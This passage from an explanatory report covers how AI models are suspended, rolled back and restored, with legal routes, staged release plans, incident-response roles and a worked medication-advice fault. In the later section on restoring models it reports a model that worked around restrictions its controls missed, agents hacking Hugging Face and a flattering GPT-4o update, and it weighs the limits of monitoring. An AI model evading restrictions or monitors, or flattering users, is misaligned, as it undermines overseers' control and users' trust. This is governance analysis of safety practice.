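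### Proof, notice and appeal

| Route | Proof required | Notice to the developer | How the developer can challenge it | Effect on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The department's own finding of an unacceptable risk; it need not publish evidence | None | Apply for a licence; sue on narrow grounds | Can end foreign access at once, and so all access if nationality can't be checked |
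| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate", and proportionate | At least ten working days, except in emergencies | EU General Court, within two months | Can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Incident reporting in California and New York | None, because the developer makes the report | Not applicable | Contest any fine in court | None directly |
| State lawsuit for an injunction | Enough to persuade a judge that the developer is probably breaking the law | Usually a hearing before the order, though an emergency order can come first | Higher state or federal courts | Whatever the judge orders, often limited to one state |
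| Product-liability lawsuit | That a defect or negligence more likely than not caused an injury | Months or years of court proceedings | Higher courts | Usually damages rather than removal |
| Italian data-protection order | Apparent breach of data-protection law | None in urgent cases | An Italian court, normally within 30 days, or 60 for a company based abroad | Can stop a service in Italy, but not copies of the weights |

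Governments have used two kinds of law to take a chatbot or model offline, export controls and data protection. These are also the two that let them act without warning and before a court has heard the developer. Acting without warning is understandable, because a warning period could give attackers time to use the model. But neither kind of law was designed for judging how dangerous a model is. The Commerce Department had to treat a conversation as an export, and the Garante could act only because chatbots process personal data.

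Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a process with meaningful standards. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. A law could allow this without slowing the response to emergencies. Officials could suspend a model immediately for, say, seven days. To extend the suspension, they would have to convince a judge with security clearance that the danger was real and that other available models did not already pose it. Under such a rule, the suspension of Fable 5 would have ended on 19 June unless the government had produced better evidence than it has made public.

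## How can a rollback be prepared, and when should the model return?

Unless a developer decides in advance who can switch a model off and what its customers will use instead, it has to decide during an emergency. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues published the first detailed proposal for making these decisions in advance. It drew on how companies respond to cyberattacks and described five groups of responses.

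| Group | What the developer can do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block known abusers, or keep access only for approved customers | Nothing for most people, if the block is narrow |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | Speed, for heavy users |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from training the model further | Some harmless answers and features |
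| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from web browsers and other tools | Products that depend on those uses |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut power to its servers or destroy it | The whole model |

Milder responses make it easier to act early because they disrupt users less. In the earlier example of a released model with a remaining benefit of 10, avoidable harm of 90 and a switching cost of 8, the developer needed an 18% chance of serious harm to justify withdrawal. Suppose that a cap on hourly requests would impose a loss of 1 on users and prevent half of the harm. The developer should impose the cap once the chance of harm exceeds about 2% (1/45). At 5%, it can therefore impose the cap immediately, without first making the case for withdrawal, and tighten the limits if the evidence gets worse.

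A developer can use a restriction on a model as an excuse to put off a rollback. To guard against this, the developer can set a deadline for each restriction and roll the model back if no one has shown by then that the restriction works.

O'Brien and colleagues divided the work of a rollback into four phases. During preparation, the developer lists the ways its model could cause serious harm, sets triggers, agrees fallbacks with customers and writes down who decides what. In the second phase, it monitors the model and investigates alarms. During execution, it contains the harm, fixes the cause and moves customers to the fallback. During recovery, it decides whether the model can return and works out why earlier tests missed the problem. Preparation affects all the later phases. For example, a contract without an emergency exception can put pressure on a developer to restore a dangerous model.

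### What later guidance added

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left open how a company should divide authority among its staff. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample chart in which an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers advise. In an emergency, the commander should not have to wait for the lawyers. The coalition also advises companies to copy logs, settings and model weights before changing anything. A model may not give the same answer twice, so investigators who lose the original records may be unable to recreate the fault. The coalition recommends rehearsing the response every quarter.

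The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) points out that a duty to report incidents does not give a company the capacity to respond to them. A developer could meet California's 15-day reporting deadline and still have no working fallback.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of triggers in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applying the criteria to ten incidents to see which would get international attention. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but harm that builds up from many small cases was harder to catch. At the peak of one incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and assessors could recognise how serious this was only because the criteria let them count related cases together.

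Gomez and colleagues also found that the EU's and California's rules mostly require reports only after confirmed harm, which developers often can't see because it happens outside their systems. They recommend acting on a few extreme dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, before anyone is hurt. For problems that are always present at a low level, such as conversations with people in crisis, they suggest reacting to an abnormal change in the rate.

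Outsiders can't easily judge how well developers have prepared. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI says it has formal plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's then-current policy 50% on this point, partly because the company promised to develop procedures instead of describing existing ones. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call current practice "fragmented and sometimes improvised", though several of them work for companies that sell AI security services.

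### A release plan for an imaginary model

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a week. The company hosts both models, and other businesses use them through its API. It has finished its tests and tried the new model on its own staff. The numbers below are illustrative, and a model with more dangerous abilities would need longer steps.

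| Share of users | Minimum time | Trigger for a rollback | Who may order it alone | Fallback | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | A serious fault at twice the old model's rate | Any engineer on call | The old model, which still serves 99% | A label in the app: trial version, may disappear without warning |
| 10% | 2 weeks | A serious fault at 1.5 times the old rate, or several reproducible examples of a new one | The safety lead or incident commander on duty | The old model, which still serves 90% | The same label, a list of known weaknesses, and four weeks' warning to businesses of the planned switch |
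| 50% | 2 weeks | The same, or a cluster of serious complaints with one cause | The safety lead or incident commander on duty | The old model, with enough spare servers for everyone | A reminder to businesses that names the fallback |
| 100% | 90 days of closer monitoring | A serious fault at 1.5 times its rate during the 50% step | The incident commander on duty | The old model, ready to serve everyone within 24 hours | A promise to keep the old model available for those 90 days |

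At every step, any engineer on call may suspend the new model for everyone if staff reproduce an attack that could help someone cause mass casualties. The company also needs a statistical stopping rule so that frequent checks don't produce too many false alarms.

Software engineers call the first step a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to give a change to some users, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgement. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, 1% of users is too small a group to reveal subtle changes, so engineers use it to look for crashes and other obvious failures.

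A company with a large chatbot can learn more than that from 1% of its users, who would have about 4 million conversations in three days. If the old model gives an unsafe answer in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, the company would expect about 200 such answers from an equally safe new model and 400 from one that was twice as bad. The company still needs the later steps to find faults that are very rare or take time to develop. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear during the first step, but it would occur about 20 times in two weeks with 10% of users.

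After the last step, the company no longer has a live comparison group, so it has to compare the two models on the same prompts.

### What happens when a trigger fires at 10%

Suppose the new model passes the first step. At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, on the ninth day at 10%, the monitoring system detects that 6 in a million conversations with the new model encourage someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine, compared with 2 in a million in a comparison group with the old model. The fault took more than a week to appear because it comes from notes the new model saves about its users. The model recorded that some people dislike advice to see a doctor, and stopped giving it to them.

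The system automatically stops adding users to the new model but does not roll it back, because so far only software has assessed the conversations. Two reviewers on call read a sample and confirm that most of the flagged answers are dangerous, while an engineer copies the logs, settings and saved notes. At five o'clock the incident commander orders a return to the old model and informs the chief executive, whose permission she does not need. The old model already serves 90% of users, so its traffic rises by only about 11% and the change takes less than an hour.

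The company sets the new model's notes aside so that the old one can't read them. It then contacts customers in the order O'Brien and colleagues recommend, starting with those for whom a failure could endanger lives, such as the makers of a mental health app. It emails other businesses and makes a public announcement. It also messages everyone who received one of the confirmed answers, urging them to speak to a doctor before changing their medicine.

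If the commander had waited for a meeting at nine on Monday, the new model would have given about 120 more dangerous answers than the old one. If the new model had reached 50% of users, the same delay would have added about 600. If the alarm had been false, the rollback would have returned a tenth of users for a few days to the model they had used until the previous week.

### Who should be able to stop a release?

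In this example, software stopped the expansion and a person ordered the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues think automatic responses may be appropriate where people would be too slow. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. They also want people to be able to act when no trigger has fired, because developers can't foresee every problem.

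In one hypothetical case, a model shuts off automatically for most customers when users mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. Angry users or a competitor could easily abuse this trigger by marking good answers as bad to take the model offline. Staff also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. A developer can reduce both problems by automating mainly the steps that are easy to undo, such as blocking an answer, pausing an agent's task or halting the expansion of a release, and leaving other decisions to someone on duty.

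If that person would have to explain a rollback to customers or investors, they will be tempted to ask for one more test first. One remedy is to give more people the power to stop a model. On Toyota's production line, any worker can halt production by pulling an Andon cord. Amazon gave its customer service staff a similar power to remove a defective product from sale. But employees who stop their company's most important model may fear for their careers, even if the rules protect them.

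In medical trials, people from outside the company help decide when to pause and resume. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials during the COVID-19 pandemic after a participant fell ill. O'Brien and colleagues describe a process in which either the company or an independent safety board can bring about a pause. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice.

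An AI developer could set up a similar panel, with fixed terms and access to the developer's logs. The panel would be more useful for restarting a model than for stopping one, because a stop may be too urgent to wait for its members to meet and study the logs, while a restart can wait. The members might be too cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster but not for benefits the public never received. The developer should therefore be able to publish its objections, and the panel should have to decide within a set time, such as ten days.

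### Who has to show that the problem is fixed?

Once staff have confirmed a serious fault, the developer should have to show that it has fixed it. The developer has the model and the logs, while critics can't test a model that is offline. If critics had to show that the fault persisted, the model could return without being fixed. But nobody can prove that a model has no faults, so the developer should have to meet specific conditions, which it publishes when it stops the model. Once it has met them, anyone who still objects should have to produce new evidence.

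If a model was suspended as a precaution and nobody has confirmed the fault, whoever suspended it should have to reproduce the problem within a few days or restore access. Otherwise a single unverified report could keep the model offline until its developer disproved it.

In 2026, OpenAI had to decide when to bring back a model it had paused, which only its own staff had been using. It had built the model to work alone for long periods, and announced around May 2026 that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes found a way around it. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and its controls on individual actions were a poor defence because each step could look acceptable by itself.

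OpenAI cut off access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, in July, it reported that there had been no serious circumvention since then.

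Restoring limited access first was sensible, because OpenAI could watch the model closely and stop it again. But the published evidence for restoring access was thin. OpenAI did not disclose how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad behaviour the monitor caught. Even if the monitor had caught every serious case in 20 replays, it might still miss up to about 14% of such cases. The replays also came from known incidents, so they could not show how well the monitor would recognise a new kind of evasion. OpenAI mentions no outside check, and it described the pause publicly only after the model was back in use. A few quiet weeks in one setting are also weak evidence of how the model will behave in others. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

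Another weakness of the monitor is that when it pauses a task, the user decides whether the alarm was false, and the user is the person who most wants the task finished. OpenAI could have someone else review a sample of these decisions.

A public model should pass a harder test before it returns. In the imaginary case, the company could write new conversations that run over a simulated month, so that the model builds up notes. It could hide some of these conversations from the engineers who make the fix. The model would return only if it encouraged people to stop their medicine no more often than the old model did, and if outside testers got the same result. It would then start again at 1%. This time it would stay at 10% for a month, because the fault took nine days to appear.

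O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and accept that some models should never return.

### Does easy rollback encourage careless release?

A developer that knows it can roll a model back may test it less thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead developers to play down risks before release and rely too much on fixing them afterwards. They could not tell how large this effect was, because some companies had delayed products for safety tests while others had rushed them out.

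A developer can reasonably take somewhat more risk when a rollback would prevent some of the harm. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 190, the developer should withhold a model with more than a 5% chance of being seriously harmful. If a rollback would prevent half of the harm, this threshold rises to about 9.5%. But releasing models nearly twice as likely to be harmful offsets almost all the protection that the rollback provides. The developer does worse still if it overestimates how much harm a rollback would prevent. At a 9% chance of harm, releasing the model is worth about +0.6 if a rollback prevents half of the harm, but about −6 if it prevents only a tenth.

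The evidence from software engineering is indirect. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This suggests that limited releases catch faults, but it doesn't show whether engineers who rely on them let more faults through. Surveys of software teams by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim found that the teams that recovered fastest from failures also tended to have fewer failed changes. If the objection were right, we would expect the opposite, although skilled teams may simply do both things well.

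Economists have studied a similar question about cars. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this with data on American seat belt laws and found no significant sign of it. But an AI developer has less reason than a driver to stay careful, because careless drivers risk their own lives, while a developer's mistakes mostly hurt other people.

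Developers who can roll back a model may test it less carefully before release. They can guard against this by relying on rollback only for harms they have shown they can stop in time, and by testing for irreversible harms as strictly as if rollback were impossible. Making rollback harder would be a worse remedy. For example, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Without an earlier version to return to, it might have tested the update more carefully, but any fault it still missed would have lasted longer.

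Developers can also set penalties for their own careless releases. Some software companies give each service an "error budget" and stop releasing new features when failures have used it up. An AI developer could likewise pause new releases after two rollbacks in a year for faults that its own tests should have caught. The developer might then avoid a rollback to prevent a pause, so serious faults that it left in place should also count toward the limit.
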